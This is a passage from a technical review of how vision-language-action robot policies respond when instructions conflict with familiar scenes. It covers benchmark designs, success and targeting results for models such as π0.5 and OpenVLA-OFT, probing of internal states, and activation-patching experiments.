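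The description must pick out one object, and both the object and the wording should be familiar from the policy's training. Fifteen of LIBERO-CF's tasks use objects that were not in the policies' fine-tuning data, so a failure there may mean only that the policy doesn't recognise the object. Small differences in wording can also matter. The demonstrations in LIBERO-Object use the instruction "pick up the cream cheese", but LIBERO-PRO's new requests use "pick the cream cheese". Zhang and colleagues avoided this extra change by reusing the requested object's own training instruction, so that only the combination of a familiar scene and a familiar instruction was new.

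Finally, the evaluation should record which object the robot goes to as well as whether it succeeds, because a robot that reaches for the right object and drops it fails the task just like one that goes to the wrong object. Zhang and colleagues record where the gripper first closes and treat the nearest object as the robot's single choice for that run. Fang and colleagues count any contact between the gripper and the requested object, and they score the scene's original task in the same way. Their measure can detect a late correction, but one run may count towards both tasks if the gripper touches both objects. The first close shows the initial choice more clearly but misses any later change of target, so a run can still succeed after the gripper first closes near the wrong object.

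### RoboTwin-IF

Ji and colleagues built these checks into RoboTwin-IF, a set of simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Each scene allows several goals from exactly the same starting state. Two instructions form a *minimal pair* if they differ in only one of six factors:

- an attribute of the object, such as colour or size
- its position relative to something else
- its rank, such as leftmost or smallest
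- the state it should end up in
- the place where it should end up
- the arm that the robot should use

In one pair of instructions, the target is the white shoe in one and the brown shoe in the other. In another pair, the robot has to put a toy car either between two objects or to the right of both.

The RoboTwin-IF generator chooses all the objects together, subject to every requirement. Many generators instead fill in a template one word at a time, which can produce an invalid pair. For example, replacing a red mug with another red object may leave two objects that fit the description, or one that the arm can't grasp. After choosing the objects, RoboTwin-IF uses the same layout for every goal, so that the instruction can't be predicted from the layout. For each goal, a motion planner must find a collision-free way for the required arm to grasp and lift the object.

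The generator then discards any goal whose description fits more than one object, which removed 1,056 tasks, about 0.5% of the total. Each object mentioned must cover at least 60 pixels in the main camera's image, and if the instruction refers to size, the larger object must look at least 12% larger in area.

A scripted expert then attempts each task three times. After every attempt, the simulator tests all the goals available in the scene, not just the requested one. An attempt can achieve the intended goal, another goal, several goals at once, or none. This check would catch, for example, a placement that counts as both "between" and "to the right". A goal also fails if an object it doesn't mention has moved by more than 4 mm or turned by more than 3 degrees. A task passes if at least two of the three attempts achieve only the intended goal. The generator produced 208,155 tasks, and the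 final collection has 68,214.

Ji and colleagues evaluated each policy on 50 scenes with two instructions each, running every instruction with ten seeds for a total of 1,000 runs. Only one instruction per scene, picked at random, had demonstrations in the fine-tuning data. This gives each scene a known scene-favoured goal, and the random choice keeps that goal from being systematically the easier one. Because the other instruction has no demonstrations, a policy using an instruction shortcut has no clear training place to retrieve, so the evaluation mainly tests for the scene shortcut. The researchers also left some awkward wording unedited, such as "the farthest to the robot phone", which a policy might fail to understand.

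### RoboFollow

RoboFollow makes the scene shortcut hard to learn in the first place. Guo and colleagues trained policies on 75 tasks but used only six kinds of starting scene, so most scenes go with many different commands. Their measure of this, *scene entropy*, is the conditional entropy H(T | s) from the example of the four kitchens. With the same number of demonstrations for every task, it is

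H = Σ (Kₛ/K) log₂ Kₛ,

where Kₛ is the number of tasks that share scene s and K is the total number of tasks. Four of RoboFollow's scenes have 16 tasks each, one has 7 and one has 4, so

H = (64/75) log₂ 16 + (7/75) log₂ 7 + (4/75) log₂ 4 ≈ 3.78 bits.

The average over the four LIBERO suites is 0.88 bits, nearly all of it from LIBERO-Goal.

The policies are then tested at four levels. L0 repeats the training conditions. L1 keeps the instruction but changes the layout. In one example, the robot must pick up the block to the right of the red ball after the red and green balls have swapped places. A policy with an instruction shortcut reaches for the block at the old position. L2 keeps the layout but combines familiar words in a new way, and L3 changes both. All the required movements occur in the training data, so a failure shouldn't be due to an unfamiliar movement.

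Some L2 instructions only describe the same target differently, such as by calling the "rightmost cube" the "red cube". The required action doesn't change, so in Chen and colleagues' terms this is a nuisance change. But it can still expose a lookup policy if the new phrase most resembles a training instruction for another object. In that case Δₖ is 1 and Δₐ is 0. Success at L2 shows that the policy can interpret a new description, but not always that it can choose a new target.

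RoboFollow scores intent and execution separately at up to three stages of a task. The intent score rewards an attempt at the right object, route or placement, even if the grasp fails. The execution score requires the robot to complete that stage. A robot loses credit if it reaches the right final state by handling the wrong object. A fifth of the score depends on the robot doing nothing unrelated after it finishes.

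### Do these tests measure goals or robustness?

The main objection to these designs is that they may test robustness to unusual inputs rather than which goal a policy pursues. A policy trained on one task per scene has never encountered the new combination of scene and instruction, and neural networks can behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. If the policy reaches for the wrong object, the error may therefore have little to do with whether it follows the scene or the instruction.

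A policy that relies on a shortcut should go to the particular destination that shortcut implies, whereas one behaving erratically should fail in scattered ways. Chen and colleagues labelled 381 runs of π0.5 on changed inputs and found that 69% followed familiar behaviour, while 4% broke down without a coherent movement. Novelty alone is also a less likely explanation if a policy tolerates nuisance changes, such as new wording and new colours, but fails when the target moves. However, no common scale exists for comparing how unusual these changes are.

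Fang and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the new instructions but removing the object that the policy had learned to pick up in each scene. This made the scene look less like the training data, so if novelty alone caused the failures, success should have fallen. Instead, average success across three policies doubled from 20% to 40%, which suggests that the old target had been drawing the arm away. However, removing an object also simplifies the scene, and most runs still failed.

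These replies make random breakdown an unlikely explanation for most errors, but a policy might still use its instructions in ordinary runs and fall back on a familiar action only when the combination of instruction and scene is strange. Better test inputs cannot remove this possibility entirely, because a shortcut that fits every demonstration can fail only on inputs outside the demonstrations. Any behavioural test that exposes the shortcut must therefore show the policy something new.

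## What do robot policies do when the instruction and the scene disagree?

Most policies make a movement learned in training and seldom go to the object named in the new instruction. Five studies published in 2026 found this, in simulation and on real robots. They differ on which learned movement the robot makes, and two of them seem to contradict each other about π0.5.

### No instruction, or the wrong words

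Fang and colleagues ran three VLAs on LIBERO with a blank instruction. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, is a later version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements instead of tokens. With proper instructions, the three policies had average success rates of 94% to 97%. The table shows their success rates with the blank instruction.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
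| π0.5 | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| π0 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction in LIBERO-Object, where the scene is enough to identify the task. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so a policy that did the same task every time would score 10%. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 both scored about 10%.

Grant and colleagues found the same contrast in other policies. With an empty instruction, GR00T N1.5 (an older version of NVIDIA's model) succeeded in 70% of runs on LIBERO-Object and none on LIBERO-Goal. X-VLA, a smaller model, scored 60% and 10%. Grant and colleagues also tested SmolVLA, which is smaller still, on MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated tasks graded by difficulty. Removing the instruction lowered its success from 85% to 82% on the easy tasks and from 62% to 41% on the hard ones. They conclude that language matters most when the scene doesn't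 determine the task.

The size of the effect is less certain. For π0.5 on LIBERO-Object, Grant and colleagues measured 31.6% success without an instruction in one batch of 500 runs and 22% in another of 50, well below the 56.6% in the table. All 50 runs of each task in the larger batch also began from the same initial state, so the runs were less varied than one would expect from 500. SmolVLA is an even clearer exception. Its LIBERO version succeeded in 89% of LIBERO-Object runs with the instruction and in none of 500 without it, although the scene alone identifies the task. An empty instruction is an unusual input, so a policy may fail on it even if it doesn't use instructions to choose between objects.

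Jiang and colleagues replaced the nouns in each instruction at random, so that "pick up the butter and place it in the basket" might become "pick up the wolf and place it in the umbrella". On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 still completed the original task in 96.6% of runs, compared with 98.2% under the normal instructions. Replacing the whole instruction with an unrelated random sentence lowered success to 64.9%. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 81.5% of runs with random nouns and 11.7% with random sentences. Random nouns may have had so little effect there because the list of words to replace omitted some that could still identify the task, such as "stove".

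Prohibitions had no visible effect on π0.5. When Grant and colleagues told it not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 of 30 under the ordinary command. Because a prohibition still names the task, this test cannot show whether the scene or the words led the robot to do it.

### A new request in a familiar scene

In LIBERO-CF, every instruction specifies a task other than the scene's usual one. The table gives Fang and colleagues' results, averaged over the benchmark's four suites.

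| Policy | Touched requested object | Touched usual object | Completed request | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Averaged across suites, every policy completed the usual task far more often than the requested one, but results varied widely between suites. π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of runs in the suite based on LIBERO-Spatial, but in only 6.0% in the one based on LIBERO-Object.

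Jiang and colleagues tested two VLAs and two world-action models on LIBERO-Object, asking for each of the other objects in a scene in turn. They also ran the VLAs on a real robot with six layouts. They counted the robot as heading for an object if it made a committed approach or tried to manipulate the object.

| Setting | Policy | Headed for requested object | Completed request | Headed for old target | Completed old task |
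|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | Fast-WAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The robots usually picked up the old target and put it in the basket, so lack of skill cannot explain these failures. Learning to predict video did not help the two world-action models, which headed for the requested object in fewer than 2% of trials.

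Fang and colleagues' real-robot results are more mixed. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and a single demonstration of each of two alternatives, then ran ten trials per instruction. In a scene with three identical white cups, most demonstrations used the middle one. The gripper touched the left cup in only 20% of the trials that called for it, and the right cup in 30%. But when they asked for a cube that was absent from the fine-tuning data, the robot succeeded in half the trials, so π0.5 could recognise and handle the cube. In four of the five failures, it reverted to the familiar task.

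Adding a second demonstration of each alternative helped in some cases. Success rose from 2 to 8 out of 10 trials both for putting a cup on a plate and for putting it in a basket. It rose from 1 to 4 for the left cup and fell from 3 to 2 for the right. Ten trials are too few to draw conclusions from the smaller differences.

### The wrong task, done well

LIBERO-PRO lets researchers compare how policies respond to new requests with how they respond to changes that leave the old action correct. Chen and colleagues fixed a fault that had kept the benchmark's new instructions from reaching the policy, then ran the official π0.5 model 500 times for each entry in the table.

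| Suite | Unchanged | Paraphrase | New object appearance | Positions swapped | New request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 94.4% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| Goal | 96.4% | 94.6% | 88.8% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| Long | 91.8% | 90.8% | 66.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% |

Paraphrasing had almost no effect, while swaps and new requests cut success by nearly half or more. GR00T N1.7 did worse. It succeeded in at most 2.2% of runs after a swap in every suite, and in about 10% of runs with a new request, except in Spatial, where it scored 51.4%. Zhang and colleagues separately tested the released π0.5 on swapped positions and got similar scores: 45.2% on Spatial, 16.6% on Object and 33.2% on Goal.

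A policy can have a low success rate even when it usually chooses the right object. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues after swaps in LIBERO-Spatial, SmolVLA's gripper first closed on the requested object 88.8% of the time, but the robot never completed the task. Researchers therefore have to look at where the arm went to find out what a policy was doing when it failed.

Chen and colleagues watched 381 runs of π0.5 on inputs they had deliberately changed. They compared each run with the original task, the new requirement and the other tasks in the demonstrations.

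| What the robot did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept to the original task | 200 | 52% |
| Did another task from training | 59 | 15% |
| Combined parts of familiar tasks | 5 | 1% |
| Met the new requirement, or nearly | 101 | 27% |
| Moved without a coherent path | 16 | 4% |

Overall, 69% of the runs resembled familiar behaviour. The share rises to 87% of 291 runs when the small target shifts and reworded locations are excluded, since the familiar action could still be right in those cases. A second person independently labelled 117 runs and agreed on 91% of them about whether the behaviour was familiar. GR00T N1.7 behaved similarly on the same 381 inputs, with familiar behaviour in 73% of runs and correct or nearly correct behaviour in 14%.

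These shares depend on which changes the researchers chose, so they don't estimate how often a robot would fail in everyday use. The differences between suites are more informative. In LIBERO-Goal, the robot carried out a training task other than the original one in 44 of 120 runs. This happened in 21 of 30 runs when the new instruction changed several parts of the command. The scene was the same throughout, so the words must have affected which wrong task the robot did. In LIBERO-Long, the robot kept to the original task in 56 of 72 runs. In LIBERO-Spatial, it put the bowl in its usual place in all 30 runs that asked for a new destination.

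### Two shortcuts in six policies

Zhang and colleagues ran six policies in the five LIBERO-Object scenes where the scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut lead to different places. The table shows where each policy first closed the gripper. Besides the policies already mentioned, they tested TurboVLA, a small, fast model, and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens.

| Policy | Runs | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
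|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly showed the scene shortcut. The three π models mostly moved to where the newly named object had been in training, even though a different object was now there. Only π0.5 closed its gripper on the requested object, which it did twice.

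π0.5 did better when the instruction stayed the same and the target swapped places with another object. It closed on the moved target in 42 of 200 runs and at the target's training place in 121. The stricter count, which leaves out targets that had landed on the other training place, gives 28. The other five policies went to the target's training place in 796 of 800 runs and never to the target. Results for π0.5 also varied widely by object. In a larger test with 50 runs per object, it reached the moved soup in 21 runs and the moved milk in none.

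When Zhang and colleagues moved objects in LIBERO-Goal, the policies also reached fewer of them as the distance grew. π0.5 reached every object moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those moved farther. The corresponding rates for π0-FAST were 80%, 50% and 3%. One would expect this pattern if the policies use the camera mainly to correct a familiar reach.

### The disagreement over π0.5

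Two studies of π0.5 on LIBERO-Object found that it seldom went to the requested object when the request was new, but they disagree about where it went instead. Jiang and colleagues found that it headed for the old target in 86.5% of trials. Zhang and colleagues found that it went to the old task's location in only 18% of runs (36 of 200) and to the new object's training location in 78.5%. The difference matters for diagnosis because a policy that keeps the old target may be ignoring the new name, whereas one that goes to the new object's training location has responded to the name.

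The choice of objects probably explains part of the difference. LIBERO-Object has ten target objects but only two training places, so a policy with the instruction shortcut will seem to keep the old target whenever the new object has the same training place. Zhang and colleagues left such pairs out, while Jiang and colleagues used every other object in each of the ten scenes, which gives 50 pairs, including pairs that share a training place. If the ten objects were split evenly between the two places, a randomly chosen new object would share the old target's training place in 4 out of 9 cases. If π0.5 goes to the old target in all of those cases and in 18% of the rest, the total is 4/9 + (5/9 × 0.18), or about 54%. An uneven split would raise the figure. The choice of pairs could explain about half of the gap between 18% and 86.5%.

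This probably isn't the full explanation. The 50 pairs in the larger study include all five from the smaller one. If π0.5 behaved the same way in both studies, and every pair had the same number of trials, those five pairs alone would send it to a third object, the one now at the training place, in about 8% of all trials (a tenth of 78.5%). But Jiang and colleagues report shares for the requested object and the old target that add up to 99.5%, leaving only 0.5% for third objects unless some trials counted towards both. The share for third objects could be larger in the results from Fang and colleagues. In their suite based on LIBERO-Object, π0.5 touched the old target in 68.8% of runs and the requested object in 11.4%, so it touched neither in at least 19.8%.

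Differences in scoring may explain some of the remaining difference between the two studies' results. Zhang and colleagues count only the first time the gripper closes. If the robot closed on a third object and then moved on to the old target, they would record the training place, while Jiang and colleagues could record the old target. Judging an approach is also less exact than locating a closed gripper. In 17% of the trials by Jiang and colleagues, π0.5 headed for the old target but did not complete the old task, a larger share than for any other policy they tested in simulation. In some of those trials, the robot might have been reaching towards a third object. Neither study reports how often the robot changed objects during a run, so this remains a guess.

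Different checkpoints (saved versions of a trained network) are a less likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues used the π0.5 checkpoint released for LIBERO. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned their own models only where no public version existed, and one existed for π0.5. Their scores with ordinary instructions also match, to the decimal in all four suites, those Fang and colleagues report for the official model, although both teams may have copied published figures. On the real robot, π0.5 had to learn from other demonstrations, so its 80.8% there is weak evidence about the LIBERO checkpoint.

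The instruction-delivery fault in LIBERO-PRO is also an unlikely explanation, because Jiang and colleagues wrote their own requests for the original LIBERO scenes and did not use LIBERO-PRO's files. If π0.5 had still received the old command, it should have completed the old task in about 98% of trials, not 69.5%. The fault cannot explain the other result either, because the arm's destination changed with the request. Wording cannot explain it either, since both studies used the same sentences as the training data.

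Part of the discrepancy therefore remains unexplained. The most direct way to resolve it would be to run the same five pairs with the same checkpoint and starting positions, and record both the gripper's first closing and the object the robot finally moves. The evidence so far supports the claim that π0.5 rarely follows a new request in LIBERO-Object, but not that it has only one of the two shortcuts.

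### Why success and sensitivity are not enough

Many of these policies succeed on familiar tasks even when the instruction is missing or wrong, so success alone does not show that a policy got its goal from the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT completed LIBERO-Object tasks without an instruction, and π0.5 completed them when the instruction contained nonsense nouns. Policies do need the instruction in LIBERO-Goal, but a policy could still succeed there by using the instruction as a lookup key, without connecting the names to the objects in view.

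Testing whether behaviour changes with the wording is not enough to show that a policy follows instructions. SmolVLA was extremely sensitive to language, in that it never completed a LIBERO-Object task without an instruction. But when it received a valid request for another object, it usually went back to the location from the scene's old task. For this policy, an instruction may work somewhat like a start signal that has to be present but has little influence on where the arm goes.

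The instruction influences where π0 sends the arm, but the arm still goes to the wrong place. Changing the name in the instruction sent the arm to a different training location in 197 of 200 runs, but never to the object. A test that only checked whether the movement changed would count all 197 runs as evidence that π0 uses language.

Strengthening the effect of the instruction can even make matters worse. Fang and colleagues computed π0.5's actions with and without the instruction and exaggerated the difference:

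a = a_without + 1.5 (a_with − a_without).

This raised the share of LIBERO-CF runs in which the gripper touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%, so some of the instruction's influence does steer the robot toward the right object. But when Zhang and colleagues applied the same method after swapping the soup with the butter, the robot reached the soup in only 5 of 50 runs, down from 21. The larger response to the word "soup" mostly made the gripper close on the butter, which now stood where the soup had been in training.

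If a robot went to the requested object when both shortcuts led elsewhere, that would be better evidence that the instruction determined the goal. In the five scenes where both shortcuts led elsewhere, π0.5 went to the requested object in 2 of 200 runs, and the other five policies never did.

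## When a robot does the wrong task, does the decoded goal match the order or the act?

When a robot obeys, the order and the act are the same, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other. Only runs in which the robot does something else can distinguish them, much as error trials distinguished the stimulus from the decision in mice. There is little evidence from such runs so far. Probes have recovered the order from policies that disobeyed it, and a comparison of internal states identified the act in most of 45 runs, but neither experiment tested the order directly against the act.

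### Why disobedient runs matter

Suppose a robot always fetched the mug in the white-tiled kitchen during training, and someone now asks it to fetch the plate there. The table shows what three probes would output.

| What the robot does | Probe that reads the order | Probe that reads the scene | Probe that reads the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the plate | Plate | Mug | Plate |
| Fetches the mug | Plate | Mug | Mug |
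| Fetches the jar | Plate | Mug | Jar |
| Stalls | Plate | Mug | None |

Runs in which the robot follows the order usually far outnumber the rest. If it does so in 960 of 1,000 runs, a probe that decodes only the order will match the act 96% of the time and look like an excellent predictor of behaviour. The probe will be wrong about the act in all 40 of the other runs, so researchers need to report its score on those runs separately.

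If the robot fetches the mug, the act differs from the order but matches the scene. Most policies behaved this way in LIBERO-Object, so a probe that matched the act there might have been decoding only the scene. The three probes all give different answers only when the robot does a third task, such as fetching the jar. LIBERO-Goal is useful here because its tasks share a single scene, so the scene can't be used to predict which task the robot will do.

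### Ranking the known tasks

Chen and colleagues analysed 45 runs of π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal. In each run they had altered a training instruction, and the robot had then done a different training task, which was neither the original one nor what the new instruction asked for. (Their final labels list 44 such runs, because they fixed the set for this analysis earlier.)

They compared internal states directly, without training a probe. π0.5's action expert takes information from the vision-language part through attention. Each image or word token supplies a key, which helps determine how much attention it gets, and a value, which is the information it passes on. For each run, the researchers computed the last layer's keys and values from the image and the altered instruction. They then computed ten more states from the same image, one for each training instruction. They treated each state as a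 single long vector φ, scaled to length 1, and measured the distance between states x and y as

d(x, y) = 1 − φ(x)·φ(y).

Identical states have a distance of 0. The executed task's rank is 1 plus the number of other training tasks whose states are closer to the altered instruction's state.

| Comparison | Runs in which the executed task came first |
|---|---|
| Internal states, same image | 34 of 45 |
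| Words of the instructions alone | 22 of 45 |
| Internal states, mixed scenes | 7 of 45 |
| Expected by chance | 4.5 of 45 |

With the same image, the executed task was among the top three in 43 runs, where chance would give 13 or 14. The executed task came first in at least 60% of runs at every layer, so the result did not depend on the layer chosen. Mixing scenes nearly eliminated the match, presumably because differences between images outweigh the effect of a few changed words.

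The word comparison used TF-IDF, which scores how similar two sentences are by the words they share, giving rarer words more weight. It does far better than chance, so the wording alone often indicates which wrong task the robot will do. The internal states rank that task first in 12 more runs. This gain is less certain than it looks because the researchers ran each altered instruction about three times, so the 45 runs may cover as few as 15 different instructions.

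TF-IDF is also a weak baseline, since it treats "put" and "place" as unrelated words. A language model gives similar states to sentences with similar meanings, whether or not it has selected a task. Repeating the ranking with the vision-language model as it was before robot training would show how much of the gain comes from meaning alone.

### The requested task was not in the ranking

The researchers compared the state produced by the altered request with the states for the ten training tasks. The altered request was not itself one of the candidates, so the test cannot show whether the state matches the act better than the order. It shows that when π0.5 receives an unfamiliar order, the resulting state is usually closest to the state for the familiar task that the robot then does.

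Adding the request as an eleventh candidate would not help. The same image and words produce the same state, so the request would have a distance of 0 and always rank first.

The state may not represent the order and the act separately. The robot may be behaving like the idealised lookup policy, with nearness measured in the network's own representation. The state would then encode the order, and the robot would go wrong because that order lies too close to another task. The ranking is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show that the action expert uses nearness to choose what to do.

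The vision-language part computes this state before the action expert draws its random starting numbers. So if identical inputs sometimes lead to different acts, no probe on this state can predict which one will follow.

### Both readings from the same words

Jiang and colleagues' probes decoded the instructed target almost perfectly from the instruction tokens of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both policies rarely went to a newly requested object, so the decoded target seldom matched what the robot did.

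A probe of the same activity could also produce an output that usually matches the act. Jiang and colleagues' scene probes were also nearly perfect, and each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes has its own usual target, so relabelling each scene with that target would turn the scene probe into an object probe. When the robot is given a new request, this probe's output would match the robot's choice in about 86% of π0.5's trials and 96% of GR00T N1.7's.

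This relabelled probe still detects only the scene, and it would be wrong whenever the robot obeyed the instruction. To show that the robot's internal activity encodes the task it actually performs, a probe would have to predict in which runs of the same scene the robot departs from the usual task.

The act may be easier to decode outside Chen and colleagues' state. The action expert's final output is the movement itself, so the act must become decodable somewhere between the instruction tokens and that output. That state comes partway between the two and contains what the action expert can draw on, but not the action expert's own activity. Decoding both the order and the act at each stage of the same runs in which the robot did the wrong task would show where the two readings diverge.

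### How behaviour leaks into a probe

Once the robot starts to move, the joint angles and camera images show what it is doing. If the robot was told to pick up the plate but is holding the mug, a probe can decode "mug" from the camera image, whatever the network represented when the run began.

*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* uses a label that sounds like a goal, "should-move-towards". The researchers recorded five successful runs of OpenVLA on each LIBERO-Spatial task and used the simulator to label every frame. In their example, the robot "should move towards" the bowl until the gripper closes on it, and then towards the plate. A probe could get the label right in these runs by detecting whether the robot is holding the bowl.

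A probe could also track only time. Suppose the gripper closes at a random moment between 45% and 55% of the way through each run. A rule that outputs "bowl" in the first half and "plate" in the second would be right in 97.5% of frames on average.

The researchers tested the probes on whole held-out runs, and accuracy was above 90% in most layers for both object states and action states. But they kept labels that were true in as few as 1% of frames and did not balance the classes, so a probe could score well on some labels by always predicting "false". They also expected action states to appear in later layers than object states but did not find this pattern, possibly because the same visible facts are enough to predict both.

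Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, tested directly whether a reading of progress depends on the order. They used a version of π0.5 trained on VLABench, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a named fruit on a plate. The progress label at time t in a run of length T is

τ = 1 − t/T,

which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A linear probe explained 95% of the variance in this label. The researchers then replayed the recorded images and joint angles with another object's name in the instruction, such as "apple" for "pear". The reading hardly changed, so the probe reported progress on the movement in view, whichever fruit the instruction named.

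The choice of layer may explain part of this result. The probe used an average over all tokens at layer 0, which here means the activity before the first layer's computation, and so before any information has passed between the words and the image. A linear probe on this average adds up a contribution from each token, so changing the noun shifts every reading in the run by the same small amount. Such a probe cannot detect whether the object in the gripper is the one in the instruction.

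The researchers next trained a probe at layer 10 on data that included the replays with swapped nouns, all labelled as having made no progress. The probe's output stayed near 1 when the noun was wrong and fell normally when it was right, but the probe explained only 33% of the variance in ordinary runs. The researchers also acknowledge that the no-progress label is a rough substitute, because nobody measured progress on the swapped task.

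This matters for monitoring, because the same policy reached for the original fruit in all ten test runs where the noun was swapped. *Progress Probes P²*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes a monitor that raises an alarm when the decoded progress falls too far behind that of a typical successful run. It separated failures from successes with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.79 in simulation and 0.78 on real robots. If changing the noun doesn't affect this monitor's probe either, a robot that smoothly fetches the wrong fruit will appear to be on schedule.

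### Motion and end state

Even if a probe does read the act, an act includes both a movement and its result. Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, measured how much each of them indicates about the verb in an instruction. They used 27,271 recordings of people operating a real robot arm, with 17 verbs such as "fold", "push" and "sweep". They trained classifiers to predict the verb from the arm's commands, from the first and last images, or from both, and estimated the information as

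I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where Y is the verb, X is the classifier's input, and H is uncertainty in bits.

The verbs have 2.72 bits of uncertainty. The motion removes 1.26 bits, the images 1.48, and the two together 1.54. Of those 1.54 bits, 0.06 are available only from the motion and 0.28 only from the images. The other 1.20 bits, or 78%, are available from either source. A second analysis, based on explained variance, gave a shared part of 69.5%.

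If a probe can tell during a run that the robot is folding a cloth, it might be using the movement or the cloth's changing shape. These two cues are easier to separate for a few verbs. For "fold", adding the motion to the images doesn't help, while for "push", adding the motion to the images helps more than adding the images to the motion.

Li and colleagues measured the recordings, not a policy's internal activity, so their figures show only what a probe could exploit. They also always gave the classifier both the first and last images. A folded cloth in the first image already suggests the verb "unfold", so some of what they attribute to the result may come from the starting scene.

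### Keeping movement out of the reading

The simplest remedy is to decode at the first frame, before the arm has moved, and to label each run by what the robot does later. Any above-chance decoding accuracy must then come from the order, the scene or the starting pose. But the policy may change its target after the first frame, since it computes new actions throughout the run.

Researchers need to train the joint-only and image-only baselines to predict the executed task, to measure how much the arm's posture and the moved objects reveal about it later in a run.

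Researchers can also match the movements by comparing tasks that begin the same way, such as putting a bowl on a stove and putting it on a plate. The arm's path to the bowl should not depend on the destination. But people may grasp a bowl differently depending on where they plan to put it, so researchers should check that the joint-only probe is at chance during the reach.

Policies that ignore instructions also make it possible to compare different orders under similar movement. GR00T N1.7 usually picks up the same item when someone requests any of the other five. If its paths are also alike, a probe that still distinguishes the five orders halfway through must be decoding the order, not the movement. Bhardwaj and colleagues matched the movement exactly by replaying one recording with different instructions. However, the robot never carries out the actions computed during a replay, so this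 method can separate the order from the movement in view but cannot show what the policy would have done.

To isolate the act, researchers need the opposite case, in which the order and the scene stay the same but the robot's choice varies. π0.5 comes close with the moved soup, which it reached in some of Zhang and colleagues' runs but not in others. Researchers could train probes to predict from the first frame which runs would succeed. A probe on the vision-language part could use only small differences between the starting scenes. If a probe on the action expert, where the random starting numbers also have an effect, predicted success much better, that would suggest that the policy selects its target there.

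## Which internal states change the target when they are swapped?

A probe can show that a network has information about the target, but not that the robot would reach somewhere else if that information were different. To find out, researchers change the network's internal activity and watch where the arm goes. Their main method is *activation patching*, in which they copy activity from one run, the donor, into another, the recipient. It takes four steps:

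1. Run the policy on the donor input, such as "pick up the banana", and save the activity at every layer and token.
2. Run it on the recipient input, such as "pick up the apple", and save the planned movement.
3. Run the recipient again with the same random starting numbers, but overwrite its activity at one chosen site with the donor's. The site might be the word "apple" at layer 5. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered activity.
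4. Compare the new planned movement with the one from step 2.

If the arm now heads for the banana, activity at that site can change the target. If the target stays the same, the policy may not use the activity there, or it may also store the information elsewhere.

Researchers changed agents' targets this way before they tried it on VLAs. In 2023, Mini and colleagues studied a small network trained to steer a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position, and they could draw the mouse to other places by editing them. The edit changed where the network registered the cheese, so the goal and the perception of it moved together.

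### A donor brings more than its goal

Swapping a robot policy's whole internal state can change its target without showing which part of the state was responsible. Suppose a robot is fetching a mug in a white-tiled kitchen, and a researcher copies its whole internal state into a run in a green-walled kitchen, where someone has asked for a plate. The arm then reaches to the back left, where the mug stood in the first kitchen. The copied state included the request for the mug, the image of a mug at the back left, and perhaps a plan to reach there, and any of these could have caused the movement.

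The effect of a patch also depends on its depth. A patch in an early layer changes information that the network still has to process, whereas a patch just before the output may replace the answer directly.

### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues made some of the largest swaps. They recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task, then gave the model a different task. At every step of the new task, they overwrote the activity at all 50 action tokens in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers with the recorded activity.

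They counted an override when the robot's actions were more similar in direction to the donor's actions than to those it would normally take on the recipient task. The main score excludes near-ties, where the two similarities differ by 0.05 or less.

| Policy | Runs | Override without ties | Override with ties | Completed its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
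| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The rates with ties for X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 come from somewhat fewer runs and use the gripper's velocity instead of the policy's action, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Even so, π0.5 is clearly the only model with a near-perfect rate.

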